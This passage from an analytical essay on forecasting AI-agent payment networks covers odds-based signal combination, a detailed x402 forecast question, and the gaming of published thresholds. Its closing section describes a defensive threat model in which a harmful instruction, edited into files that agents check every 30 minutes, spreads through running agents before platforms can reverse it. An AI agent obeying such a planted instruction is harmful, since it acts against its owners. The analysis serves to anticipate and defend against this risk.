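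The 10% threshold for unapproved spending is high enough to exclude small trials, such as letting an agent reorder printer ink. It is still modest compared with programming, where newer Claude Code users already auto-approve every action in about 20% of sessions. Requiring the share to stay above the threshold for two consecutive quarters would exclude a spike caused by a short promotion. A change in a default setting could still push the share over 10% without any change in trust, but the same money would be at risk. Because one company may run all the agents, this signal shows only that owners accept the kind of delegation that open trade would need.

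### Combining the signals

An observer can combine signals by multiplying odds:

odds after both signals = odds before × effect of one signal × effect of the other

A 10% chance that a network will become consequential is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose the network reaches the threshold for loyal buyers, and this triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. If it then reaches the threshold for joint incidents, and this independently triples the odds again, they become 9 to 9, or 50%.

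Here, two signals are independent if, among networks with the same eventual outcome, seeing one doesn't make the other more likely. Loyal buyers and independent receipts fail this test because much of the same money counts towards both. If the receipts add no information beyond what the loyal buyers provide, the chance stays at 25%.

| What the observer knows | Odds | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| No indicators checked yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
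| Loyal buyers | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Loyal buyers, and receipts that only repeat the signal | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Loyal buyers, and receipts that add a little (odds × 1.5) | 4.5 to 9 | 33% |
| Loyal buyers and joint incidents, if independent | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| The same two, but buyers leave after a new fee (odds × 0.5) | 4.5 to 9 | 33% |

A practical rule is to count only the strongest signal of each kind. Signals of different kinds can still have a common cause. For example, a boom in some token could attract both new buyers and new fraudsters, so an observer should check for such causes before multiplying.

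An indicator that falls short of its threshold is also evidence. If a signal appears in 60% of consequential networks and 20% of the others, its presence triples the odds that a network is consequential, and its absence halves them (40% divided by 80%). But five of the nine indicators have not been measured as defined, and counting them as below their thresholds would make the result falsely reassuring.

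One kind of signal would justify collecting more data, and two unrelated kinds would justify paying for the expensive study comparing firms that use the network with similar firms that don't.

### A forecast question in full

A threshold becomes a forecast once it has a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. The source used to decide it needs particular care, because the data may turn out to be unavailable. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an expert checked 100 of the paper's questions and threw out three for this reason. In two cases the permitted sources did not publish the data, and in the third a US government shutdown had stopped its collection. The question below therefore relies on a public ledger and has a fallback.

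| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Will x402 services in Coinbase's catalogue receive at least $1 million from independent payers on Base in each of three consecutive calendar months of 2027? |
| Dates | Opens 1 January 2027, closes 31 December 2027, resolves by 31 March 2028 |
| What counts | USDC payments relayed by a facilitator on Allium's or x402scan's list, to an address in the catalogue on the last day of the month |
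| What does not count | Payments within one wallet or one cluster, using the clustering rules that Ling and colleagues published in July 2026 |
| Limits | If two clusters pay each other, only the net amount counts. No payer cluster can contribute more than $100,000 a month. |
| Source | Base's public ledger and monthly saved copies of the catalogue. The question's host publishes the calculation. |
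| Fallback | If the catalogue disappears, the last saved copy applies. Three analysts with no financial interest in x402 settle any dispute by majority vote. |
| Resolution | Yes if three consecutive months meet every condition, otherwise No |

The $100,000 limit means that at least ten separate payers have to take part. Without it, one enthusiastic company could settle the question alone.

An opening forecast of about 5% seems reasonable. Even if all of x402intel's $32,900 came from independent payers, receipts would have to grow 30-fold in about a year, doubling every two and a half months. Hodge's count of agents on x402 was already falling by September. The x402intel figure covers about 30% of calls. If the missing calls were worth the same on average, the full amount would be about $110,000, so better measurement alone would not close the gap.

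If the answer were "no", agents could still be spending heavily through cards or on other blockchains, so forecasters would need separate questions for those.

### Gaming the thresholds

Publishing a threshold gives fakers a target. Ling and colleagues expect the same inflation in any blockchain measure that is subsidised and tied to leaderboards or tokens. Observers should keep these indicators out of public rankings. Keeping the rules secret is a poor alternative because outsiders can't check them. Artemis's secret filter also seems to have let suspicious payments through.

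It would be better to publish the definition but pick the sellers to audit at random each month, after the payments are in. If 50 of 200 sellers are fake and auditors check 20 at random, they have less than a 1% chance of missing every fake. Analysts can also check whether reported figures cluster just above the threshold. If 12 networks report between 1,000 and 1,050 loyal buyers and none reports between 950 and 999, some of them are probably aiming for the threshold.

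Operators have the opposite incentive with joint incidents, which they would rather hide. A low count may mean that owners are withholding logs, and auditors would need victims' records to check.

### Changes that give no warning

Slow indicators cannot warn of a change that takes hours. Suppose a monthly figure comes out two weeks after the month ends. Just before the next release, the latest figure is about six weeks old. If activity doubles every week, the true level is by then about 64 times as high.

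Alexander predicted that once a milestone such as autonomous crypto trading became possible, tens of thousands of agents would be doing it on hundreds of sites. Payments have not clearly developed that way. ASPERN can match only 584 of its 39,843 paying addresses to a named agent, although some of the others may also be agents. But a harmful instruction could spread through agents already running, without new users or money.

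The off-site response test is meant for this case because it measures, before anyone sends a harmful instruction, how many agents would act on one. It would work best alongside a rehearsal in which platforms time how long they take to reverse an edit and owners practise pausing their agents. If agents check their instructions every 30 minutes, the interval set in Moltbook's files from February, a harmful edit could reach nearly all the active ones within half an hour. A platform that needs two hours to reverse the edit would be too late for most of them.
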